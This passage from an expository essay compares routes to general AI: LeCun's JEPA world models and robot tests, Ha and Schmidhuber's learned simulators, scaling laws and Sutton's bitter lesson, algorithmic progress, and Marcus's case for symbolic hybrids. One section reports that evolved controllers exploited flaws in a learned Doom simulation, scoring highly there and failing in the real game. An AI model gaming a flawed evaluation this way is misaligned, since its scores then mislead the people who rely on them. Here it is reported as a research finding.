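This is smallest at c = 0, where the pen will not land. Similarly, if a pixel will be black (0) when the pen falls one way and white (1) when it falls the other, the best guess is 0.5, or grey, so the predicted frame shows two faint pens. In general, squared error is lowest at the average of the possible futures, and averaging several sharp pictures produces a blurred one.

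In 2017 LeCun's remedy was adversarial training, in which one network proposes a future and a second learns to tell proposals from real footage. A pen lying on the left or the right would pass as real, but a blend of the two outcomes, showing two grey pens, would not. LeCun said such networks worked "amazingly well", but in 2022 he proposed that machines should stop predicting pixels.

### Ha and Schmidhuber's learned simulation

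In March 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* presented a complete system of roughly the kind LeCun had described. Schmidhuber had proposed the basic design, a controller with a learned model, in 1990. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the 2018 system was the first to make the idea work at scale on pixels. Fortune (2026) traces many current world-model projects back to that system.

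Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 runs of a racing game, with a program pressing the controls at random. They then trained the three parts of their system in turn.

The image encoder compresses each frame into a vector z of 32 numbers. It was trained together with a decoder that redraws the frame from z, and both were adjusted until the redrawn frames resembled the originals.

The memory is a recurrent network, which carries a running summary h from one step to the next. It takes z, h and the chosen action a, and outputs a probability distribution over the next z:

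P(z_{t+1} | a_t, z_t, h_t)

The distribution is a mixture of several bell curves, so the memory can represent the monster shooting and not shooting as separate possibilities instead of averaging them into one prediction.

The controller multiplies z and h by a table of weights to get an action. In the racing game it had only 867 weights, compared with nearly 4.8 million in the other two parts. Ha and Schmidhuber found these weights with a form of artificial evolution, which tries many sets, keeps those that score best and generates variations on them.

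The racing game counts as solved at an average score of 900. A controller that received only z scored 632, and one that received both z and h scored 906, compared with 838 for the best earlier result. The second controller practised in the real game and never planned ahead, so its success is evidence that learning to predict produces useful representations, but it provides little evidence about planning.

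The second experiment used a scene from the game Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs for as long as possible. The task counts as solved if the player survives for 750 time steps, and a run lasts at most 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the memory to predict the player's death as well as the next z, so that it could simulate the game. The controller practised entirely inside this simulation, and survived for about 1,100 steps in the real game.

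In early attempts, however, evolution had produced agents that moved in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick worked in the real game, so Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulation more random, using a setting called temperature.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the simulation | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
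| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Moving at random in the real game gives 210 steps, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the simulation did worse in the real game than random movement. Anyone who had only the simulation scores would have chosen one of them. LeCun had conceded this problem in his lecture. It is worse than simple inaccuracy because training a controller to get high scores also steers it towards the places where the model is wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber also warned that random play had been enough to train the model only because the games were simple. In a harder world, an agent would have to explore, improve its model and explore again.

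### Predicting an encoding instead of a picture

An encoder that learns by reconstructing images has to devote capacity to whatever they contain. LeCun (2022) proposed avoiding this with the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an encoding of the future instead of reconstructing it. His standard example is a camera filming the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether somebody walks in or the light changes, which the present frame does not show.

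Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, present one of the simplest versions, which LeCun co-wrote. If o is a camera frame and a is an action, then

z_t = enc(o_t)

ẑ_{t+1} = pred(z_t, a_t)

loss = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖²

The encoder turns the current frame into a vector, and the predictor uses it to estimate the vector for the next frame. The encoder also processes the actual next frame, and the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual vectors. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the loss. If the predictor cannot predict how leaves will flutter, the encoder can lower the loss by omitting the leaves from its vectors.

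But the encoder can lower the loss even further by leaving everything out. Suppose the encoder and the predictor both output (5, 5) for every frame. The loss is then zero, the best possible value, but the encoding contains no information. Researchers call this collapse. It cannot happen when a network predicts pixels, because the camera supplies the right answer, whereas in JEPA the encoder helps produce the answer used to compute its own loss.

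*CF-JEPA* (2026) lists several ways to prevent collapse. One is to freeze an encoder that has already learned from other images. Another is to penalise encodings whose numbers stay constant or duplicate one another. A third, which Meta's video models use, is to compute the target with a slowly changing copy of the encoder and not let the error alter that copy directly. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues point out that researchers have only a limited theoretical understanding of why.

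LeWorldModel adds a single term to the loss. To compute it, the program projects a batch of encodings onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction depart from a standard Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. A collapsed encoder puts every value at one point, which produces a large penalty. Matching the bell curve in every direction forces the encodings to spread out.

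To plan, a person gives the system a picture of the goal, o_g. The program encodes it as z_g and looks for a sequence of H actions that minimises

‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

The search samples many random action sequences, uses the predictor to work out where each would lead, and keeps those that end nearest the goal. It then samples new sequences around those and repeats the process. The robot carries out the first few actions, takes a new picture and plans again. The networks learned the model, but people wrote the search, which works on lists of numbers, not symbols. LeCun's programme therefore falls partly under the addition claim.

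*LeMémoire* (2026) points out that JEPA's predictor, because it is trained by regression, still learns the average of the futures that its inputs allow. The encoder can leave out details such as the leaves, but if a robot needs to know which way the pen will fall, the prediction can still lie between the two answers.

### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arms

Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the largest published test of the idea on real robots. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder of up to a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding patches of each clip and predicting their encodings. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The recordings included the arm's position but had no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded.

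Researchers tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a system that imitates recorded robot movements. Octo had learned from more than a million recordings, compared with about 23,000 for V-JEPA 2's predictor. Each figure is an average over the two laboratories, with ten trials in each.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
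| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

This result supports LeCun's view, because a model trained mostly by observation, with a little robot data added, beat a system trained by imitation on far more robot data. The figures are rough, though. The robot placed the box in 65% of trials but grasped it in only 25%. Since a robot has to grasp a box before placing it, the two tests must have differed in difficulty or in what counted as success.

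The robot also had more human help than readers might expect from the term "zero-shot planning". For picking and placing, people supplied the final goal and two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The program switched from one picture to the next on a fixed schedule, so a person had divided the task into steps and the robot planned the movements within each step. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked. They say that long plans remain an unsolved problem because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

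V-JEPA 2 showed a similar limit outside robotics. Given a video of someone cooking, it predicted the person's next action one second in advance better than any earlier system, with a relative improvement of 44%, but its accuracy fell at longer intervals.

### A proof and a failure

In the spring of 2026 LeCun co-authored two papers that give quite different impressions of JEPA. The first, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026), gives a guarantee about when an encoder recovers the quantities that govern a scene, such as an object's position and speed, without scrambling them together.

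They consider a world with N independent quantities, z, each following a bell curve. A camera turns z into a picture by some unknown process, and the encoder turns the picture into a vector, h(z). Between one view and the next the quantities drift:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. Training moves h(z′) closer to h(z) while keeping the encodings Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues proved that the average squared distance is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and that it reaches this minimum only if h(z) is z, possibly rotated or reflected.

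This is because distortion makes a quantity harder to predict. If ρ is 0.9, a quantity has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, but the correlation falls to 0.81 for a purely quadratic distortion of it and about 0.73 for a cubic one. An encoder that mixes in any distortion therefore has a higher loss. A rotation does not harm planning, because it leaves distances unchanged. Klindt and colleagues checked the proofs by computer, taking some standard background results as given.

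They also proved a converse, that among worlds whose quantities are independent and drift with additive noise, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee. Many quantities a robot deals with are not Gaussian, such as whether a door is open or shut, or the angle of a joint that returns to its starting point after a full turn. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) examines rotations, viewing directions and jointed arms, and concludes that the shape imposed on the encodings should match the shape of the quantities. A designer must therefore know something about the world beforehand or find a way for the machine to discover it. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) adds that accurate prediction does not in general recover the causes behind what a system observes, though it proves that a JEPA can recover them under further assumptions about how actions affect them.

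The second paper, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), tested several learned models on Push-T, a simulated task in which the program must push a T-shaped block into position. LeWorldModel succeeded in 94% of trials under familiar conditions. In a further set of trials, it succeeded in 50.8% with nothing altered, but in only 6% after the researchers changed the background colour. The success rate of PLDM, another JEPA, fell by the same amount. A system with a frozen encoder, trained beforehand on other images, fell less, from 20% to 10%, but its success rate was already low.

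The argument for JEPA discarding details applies only to details that cannot be predicted. A background colour that never changes during training is irrelevant but perfectly predictable, so the loss gives the encoder no reason to ignore it. The models were also small; LeWorldModel has 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. Maes and colleagues think that both larger scale and better designs may be necessary.

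They also found that the size of a model's prediction errors hardly distinguished the plans that succeeded from those that failed. This is more awkward for the programme, because training works by reducing prediction error. A low error should therefore indicate a good model, but it was a poor guide to whether anyone could plan with it. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, a program that simply copied expert demonstrations succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 72% for LeWorldModel and 86% for the best planner.

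Researchers are trying to make learned world models cope better with changed conditions. *LeMémoire* gives the predictor a memory of its own past transitions, so that it can adjust to new friction or delays without retraining. In tests across 82 altered conditions, this worked better than further training at test time when the changes went beyond the training range or when several occurred together.

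### Rivals that generate the future

LeCun's competitors mostly agree that machines should learn a model of the world. They disagree about whether it should produce pictures.

Danijar Hafner and collaborators developed the Dreamer systems, which descend from Ha and Schmidhuber's design but train the encoder and the memory together. The systems learn a model by reconstructing pixels, and the agent then practises inside it. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings of human play, without practising in the game itself. Obtaining diamonds takes thousands of actions in a row, a far longer task than any V-JEPA 2 attempted. However, Minecraft is a simulation, and Dreamer, unlike JEPA, uses rewards.

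Google DeepMind's Genie systems generate whole environments. Genie 3 produces a scene that a user can move through in real time. Nvidia's Cosmos generates video for training robots, and Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs builds three-dimensional scenes.

The blurring argument applies to a network that must give one answer under squared error. A modern video generator samples one of many possible futures, so it can show the pen lying on the left one time and on the right the next. The argument therefore counts less against these systems than LeCun's slogans imply. His other objection, that generating every detail wastes effort, has better support. When Assran and colleagues used both models to plan a robot's actions, Cosmos took four minutes per action and V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. In the same laboratory, the robot never succeeded in picking up and placing an object with Cosmos, but with V-JEPA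 2 it did so in 80% of trials with a cup and 50% with a box. However, the researchers evaluated a tenth as many candidate actions at each step with Cosmos. Its makers might also have got better results than Assran and colleagues, who were working on V-JEPA 2 and believed they were the first to report controlling a robot with Cosmos.

Generated video can also be useful for purposes other than planning. Techstrong's *From Words to Worlds* (2026) reports that the video company Runway compared how eight robot-control programs performed in its simulator and on real robots, and found a correlation of 0.95. The figure is the company's own and comes from a small sample. The same trade report says that no model scored above 52% on What-If World, a 2026 test of causal prediction.

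The term "world model" now covers so much that some of the disagreement is about what the term means. LeCun, speaking at Brown University (2026), defined it as a system that predicts the next state from the present state and an imagined action. Li defines it more broadly in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), as a model that learns "the statistical structure of space and time". A program that generates convincing scenery without modelling actions would satisfy Li's definition but not LeCun's. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in 蒋's *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026), says that the term has come to stand for whatever present AI lacks, and that nobody knows whether an internal representation of physical reality would bring the general intelligence people hope for.

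### LeCun against language models

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, in Paris. He is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun runs it. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. In early June it had about a dozen staff and no product. The funding reflects investors' hopes and is not evidence of what the method can do. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) names AMI Labs as a leading example of secrecy in the field, so for now outsiders have to judge LeCun's programme by academic papers like the two from that spring.

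LeCun gave his fullest recent case against language models in a keynote at ECCV 2026, a computer-vision conference, which 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reproduces in Chinese. He granted that AI writes code, does mathematics and wins mathematical olympiads, but said there was still no household robot or car that can drive itself anywhere. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, he said, while companies have vast amounts of recorded driving and still cannot train such a car by imitation. In his view, intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks quickly rather than a store of trained skills. He told the audience to stop working on generative models and language models.

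He supported this with a calculation. The public text on the internet comes to about 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying about one byte a second. The published text credits a four-year-old with 60,000 waking hours, but four years contain only about 35,000 hours in all, so this is probably a slip for 16,000. With 16,000 hours the sum is

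2,000,000 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A small child has thus taken in about as much data by eye as a large language model gets from text.

The calculation is less damaging than it sounds. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, whereas people wrote the text to convey something, so the two cannot be compared byte for byte. People born blind also grow up with common sense, although LeCun counts touch as well as sight. The comparison also raises a problem for his own programme. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the robot using it dropped or missed the box in most attempts to grasp it. If a child manages with so much less, a lack of video does not explain these failures. This fits LeCun's view that today's learning methods are inefficient, but it gives no reason to think that JEPA has solved that inefficiency.

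Language models have meanwhile passed several limits that LeCun set for them. In a 2022 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, he said that no model trained on text alone, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots were answering that sort of question correctly within about a year. In talks from 2023 he argued that a model that writes one token at a time must drift into error. If each token has a probability e of going wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

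(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000 this is about 0.00004. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. If that were so, language models could almost never produce the long programs and proofs they now do. A model can go back and correct a mistake, much as V-JEPA 2's robot takes a new picture after each action so that its errors do not accumulate.

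LeCun still makes the general claim that language models cannot truly reason or plan, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers them useful but no route to real intelligence. His claim about reasoning is hard to reconcile with what he concedes about mathematics, unless "reason" means something that solving an unfamiliar olympiad problem does not require. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*, describes a study posted on 29 October 2026 in which LeCun and Balestriero report that a small model with well-chosen data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. A better representation would support LeCun's view, but the robot and game results show that good representations do not always lead to good actions.

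### Where robots make a difference

LeCun's claims about the physical world have held up better than his claims about language, partly for a technical reason. A language model chooses its next token from a fixed list and can give each one a probability, say 50% for "left" and 50% for "right", so it never has to average them. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video or every possible movement of an arm, so the problems of blurring and irrelevant detail arise for cameras and robots but hardly at all for text. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a related point when he told ABC News that picking up a coffee mug involves the shape of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup.

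In September 2026 LeCun challenged an audience of specialists to name a general household robot. The continued lack of one is fair evidence that something is missing, but it does not favour JEPA over its rivals, since JEPA has not produced such a robot either. His example of cars even points towards hand-built models. He told the same audience that the cars closest to driving themselves rely on a great deal of built-in engineering, including explicit models of the world that people constructed, rather than on imitating huge amounts of data.

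## The view that general methods and more computation will suffice

The self-driving cars that LeCun described rely on hand-built models. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a reason to expect that such models will be replaced. Sutton argued that researchers who build their own knowledge of a task into a system do better at first, then stop improving, and are finally overtaken by general methods that use far more computation.

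Sutton thought that general methods do better in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. The computing power available during a single research project hardly changes, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Over a longer period computing power grows enormously, and methods that can use it gain the advantage. Sutton accepted that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle. In practice, he argued, time spent on one takes time away from the other, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale up.

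He gave four examples. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In a speech-recognition contest of the 1970s, entrants that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation. In vision, deep learning displaced the hand-designed features of earlier programs.

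Sutton concluded that only search and learning seem to scale without limit. He argued that designers should build in methods that can discover things rather than what people have already discovered, including simple ideas about space, objects and symmetries.

Sutton picked these four fields because the lesson held in them. Each also has a clear measure of success, such as a won game or a correct transcript, that search and learning can optimise for. Learning played little part in the 1997 chess program, so that example does not favour learned representations. People wrote the program's search procedure, which was of the kind Newell and Simon thought central to symbol systems. The lesson therefore counts against hand-written knowledge of a particular domain, but only partly supports the claim that a system can learn everything it needs.

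### The same idea in 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) had already measured the growth that Sutton's argument relied on. Between 2012 and late 2017, the computation used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months and grew more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace for computer chips, would have given a sevenfold increase. Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers paying to use more chips at once.

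OpenAI was more cautious than people who cite the figure often are. In the analysis behind its chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, it named algorithms and data as the other two drivers of progress and conceded that massive computation sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms. It also listed important results that had needed little computation, including the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. By OpenAI's figures, training the Transformer took about 15 times as much computation as the 2012 ImageNet winner and about 1/20,000 as much as AlphaGo Zero, also from 2017.

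The computation used in the largest training runs did not keep growing as fast as it had in 2012–2017. According to Our World in Data, computation for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, at 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If the largest runs had kept growing tenfold a year after AlphaGo Zero, the biggest run of 2026 would have used over 100,000 times as much computation as GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate, but these omissions are very unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

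Some people were already asking in 2018 whether scale would solve the problems critics had raised. In March Richard Ngo, then a blogger and later a researcher at OpenAI, published *Deep learning – deeper flaws?*, which summarised four sceptical papers and essays, including Marcus's appraisal and Irpan's essay on reinforcement learning. Ngo was fairly confident that the next breakthroughs would come from neural networks of some kind. He thought enough engineering and computation might overcome some of Marcus's ten problems without new insights, but that others were more fundamental.

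When the post appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter went further, writing that people had often declared some type of problem beyond neural networks, only for minor changes and much more data and computation to solve it. The commenter thought most of the problems in Ngo's summary might be solved the same way, though a few real insights might still be necessary. Another participant replied that causal inference was the wrong sort of problem for neural networks, at any scale. The two tried to arrange a bet but never found a test that both would accept. The first commenter proposed betting that within five years a two-legged robot would learn from scratch to run over rough ground, and the other replied that this would be neither a surprise nor a major step towards general intelligence.

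### What a scaling law predicts

Neither Sutton nor OpenAI gave a formula connecting scale to performance. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues supplied several in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured a language model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss is the average of −ln p. As long as data and training time were plentiful, the loss L fell smoothly with the number of weights N:

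L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant. Multiplying N by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, whatever the starting size. A model with a loss of 3.0 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among e³, or about 20, equally likely tokens. With ten times as many weights, its loss falls to 2.52, equivalent to a choice among about 12. Another tenfold increase lowers the loss to 2.11, equivalent to a choice among about 8. The second increase reduces the loss by less than the first and adds 90 times the original number of weights.

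GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was more than ten times the size of any earlier network. Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that many people, himself included, had expected diminishing or even negative returns, but that the benefits of scale had continued. Measured by loss, returns had been diminishing all along, but the surprise was that performance kept improving along the same curve. Scott Alexander later told Marcus in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that people had spent about ten years expecting scaling to stop working, and that it had kept working. This is a fair argument from experience against anyone who predicts an imminent halt, but it is little evidence of what further scaling will achieve.

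We can learn little about that from the law either. It predicts the average loss over all tokens, and most tokens in a long proof are routine, so a model that gets the one crucial step wrong can have nearly the same loss as a model that gets it right. The law also assumes that the training method stays the same, and it covers only the first stage of a modern model's training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after the first stage. But nobody can tell from the loss whether a larger model will reliably apply a rule to new cases, which Marcus doubted.

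### The human design inside general methods

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*, saying that deep learning had moved human ingenuity rather than removed it. People had built convolution into vision networks, and making a network learn the same thing would raise the cost "by many orders of magnitude". People also chose the architecture and the training regime. If a network misread a stop sign because it could not judge colours under changing light, engineers might collect more training images, but they would then be putting their knowledge into the images and labels instead of the program. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) reports that Shimon Whiteson, a reinforcement-learning researcher, made a similar case against Sutton's examples.

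Sutton did mention convolution, writing that modern vision networks "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". But taken literally, his advice would rule out convolution too, because he listed symmetries among the things designers should not build in, and the idea that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left is a symmetry.

Learning did later largely replace the structure that convolution builds into image networks. In 2020 Google researchers adapted the Transformer to images, cutting each picture into patches and leaving out most of what convolution assumes. These networks did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional ones when trained on about a million photographs, but as well or better when trained on about 300 million. This fits LeCun's remark to Manning that a network without the structure only needs more training. Here it needed at most a few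 hundred times as much data, which is a lot but was still feasible, whereas Brooks had made the requirement sound prohibitive.

The Transformer also has a structure that people designed. Its main component, attention, compares the vector for each token with the vectors for the others, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to mix in information from the most relevant tokens. This procedure contains nothing about grammar, and unlike convolution it does not assume that neighbours matter most, because training determines which tokens are relevant. So Brooks was right that general methods embody human design, but the particular assumptions have become weaker as data and computation have grown, as one would expect from Sutton's argument. A reader who commented on Brooks's post described the design problem well, saying that the trick is to encode knowledge that rules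 out wrong solutions but not right ones.

Brooks also objected that the improvement of chips was slowing, that a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for computing where a brain needs 20, and that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs. The use of computation kept growing despite the slowdown in chips because companies spent more. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. At that rate, the company's annual bill would in 2029 pass $1 trillion, OpenAI's 2018 figure for the world's yearly spending on hardware. Growth that relies on bigger budgets has to slow much sooner than growth from cheaper computation, which Sutton's argument relied on.

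### Sutton against language models

Sutton disagreed with the many people who took the success of language models as the greatest confirmation of the bitter lesson. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he granted that these models use massive computation, but said that they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He argued that they learn from text what a person would say next, but do not learn what works from the results of their own actions, have no goal in the world outside the text, and stop learning once people start using them. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

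This is close to what Brooks had told Sutton in 2019, that collecting human knowledge in a training set is still a way of building it in. But Sutton concluded that the machine should do without the designers' contribution, while Brooks wanted designers to admit it and make it efficiently.

Sutton's description fits the first stage of training better than the second. When a model practises programming by reinforcement learning, it can run its code and learn from whether the tests pass, which is a kind of experience even if engineers set the exercises. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast from April 2024, roughly when the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. The timing gives only suggestive support to Sutton's belief that experience teaches things that text does not. But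 the companies started from networks already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Nobody has shown that an agent could reach the same level without that text, or that the text will later become a hindrance, as his argument requires.

### How much came from better algorithms

Using more computation and using it better are different kinds of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate them. They put 179 models on one scale, using results from 38 benchmarks. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. They then described each model's capability C by

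C = k · ln F + b

F is the number of operations in training, k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the training recipe, including the data. To estimate k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, each of which used a single recipe at several sizes. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the computation adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39. With an unchanged recipe, getting from GPT-4's score to GPT-5's would take about 500 times the computation.

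But the recipe improved. The best models gained about 0.55 a year, of which b accounted for about 0.30. A b of 0.30 means that the computation needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold each year. This estimate is very rough, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, depending on which Llama generation k is taken from. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to computation growing about 4.5-fold a year, close to the 4.3-fold growth that Our World in Data reports.

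Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ operations, less than a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also attributed much of the progress to better algorithms. Kaplan and McCandlish led the 2020 paper on scaling laws, so they are not inclined to underrate scale.

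Better algorithms and more computation depend on each other, so computation may still matter as much as people thought. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. His example is mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Using invented numbers, he supposes that it might make a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Similarly, the Transformer took little computation to invent but became important because of the results people got by training enormous versions of it.

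Finding better algorithms also takes computation, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, assumes that the rate of software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45. Under that assumption, doubling research computation without adding labour speeds up progress by about 37%. Kaplan called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This helps explain why Anthropic spends so much on chips even though it credits algorithms for progress, but that spending also covers running its models for customers.

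The evidence therefore fits poorly with the view that progress requires only more chips. It fits better with Sutton's view, because he recommended general methods that make good use of computation and never said that the methods of 2019 were the best ones.

### Why better algorithms are not symbols

Most of what counts as algorithmic progress has nothing to do with symbols, so Marcus and other advocates of hybrids cannot claim most of these gains for their view, even though people had to add something besides computation. In the earlier example of a network with a single weight, moving the weight by a tenth of the slope cut the error from 2 to 0.72. Moving it by a quarter of the slope would have brought the error to zero in one step. Choosing the better step size is algorithmic progress in the sense that Ho and colleagues measure, because it gets the same result with less computation. The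 network still consists of learned numbers, with no added rules or variables.

Mixture of experts and cleaner training data are improvements of the same general kind. Adding symbol manipulation would be different, for example connecting the network to a program that stores the grandparent rule and applies it to any names it receives. That might also raise b. Some of the rise in b may also reflect better harnesses, because the benchmark results came from set-ups with different amounts of ordinary code around the models. Because b is a single number for the quality of a recipe, separating these contributions would require knowing what the designers changed, and the leading companies publish little of that.

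## The view that learning must be combined with symbols and built-in structure

Most of the measured gains from better algorithms came from improving ordinary deep learning, so advocates of hybrids need a more specific argument. They say that trained networks fail in particular ways, and that symbols and built-in structure would remove the identifiable causes of those failures. Marcus has made this case at the greatest length, notably in his January 2018 list of ten limits of deep learning.

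### What lay behind the ten limits

Neural networks do well on inputs that resemble their training examples and badly on others, and five of Marcus's ten criticisms of deep learning follow from this weakness. He wrote that deep learning needs huge amounts of data, transfers poorly to new situations, struggles with inferences that go beyond the given text, relies on the world staying stable, and gives answers that nobody can fully trust. In one experiment he cited, Robin Jia and Percy Liang gave networks a reading comprehension test and added distracting sentences to the passages. Average accuracy across sixteen networks fell from 75% to 36%, although the passages still contained the right answers.

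Three more limits come from the form in which a network stores what it learns. Marcus argued that it learns correlations among features that all have equal standing, as in a plain list. A list gives no natural way to represent a clause inside another clause, the difference between a cause and a correlation, or general knowledge that people already have, such as Newton's laws. For example, children's height and vocabulary rise together, but a network that has learned this correlation may not capture the fact that teaching a child new words will not make the child taller.

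The remaining two are problems for engineers. A network's weights have no names, unlike the variables in a program, so it is hard to find out why the network gave a particular answer. The network is also hard to build on. Marcus, borrowing a comparison from the researcher Léon Bottou, wrote that engineers assemble an aircraft from simpler parts whose performance they can guarantee, while machine learning offers no comparable guarantees.

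Marcus's clearest example is an invented word. A "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears this can say at once whether they have a schmister, and can work out that their parents probably no longer do. In symbols,

x is a schmister of y if x is a sister of y and 10 < age(x) < 21

Like the grandparent rule, this definition works for every family. The networks of 2018 could not use a sentence like this. They would have needed many pairs of people, each labeled as schmisters or not, to estimate the age limits.

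Marcus did not propose dropping deep learning. He compared it to a power screwdriver in a workshop that also needs hammers and wrenches. He also admitted that symbolic systems on their own had often been brittle.

### What operations over variables would add

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus used the equation y = x + 2 to explain what he wanted from symbols. Here x is a variable, the number 3 is an instance, setting x to 3 is a binding, and addition is an operation. Programmers define operations without reference to any data, so the operations work for values that nobody has tried. A trained network only approximates a function from examples. Marcus described one mathematics network that could correctly add as many as six ones but failed at seven, whereas a loop in an ordinary program would still work. He had found a similar limit in his own experiments in the 1990s, in which simple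 networks learned to copy even numbers but not odd ones.

Marcus conceded that operations over variables do nothing to explain learning. Lenat's Cyc project took thousands of person-years, and Marcus called its results so far "not ... compelling". Cyc could draw subtle inferences about who knew what at each point in *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after its engineers had translated the plot into logic by hand. GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, accepted any text without such translation but lost track of what the text described. When Marcus gave it a story about clothes left at the dry cleaner's and asked where they were, it answered "at my mom's house". In a story where six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, it gave the total as seventeen.

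The best reason to combine the two traditions is that Cyc could reason but not read, while GPT-2 had the opposite problem. Marcus added that successful hybrids already existed, such as Google Search, which combines neural networks with a symbolic database of facts. But he knew of no public measurement of how much each part contributed, and a search engine requires much less than general intelligence.

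### What to build in

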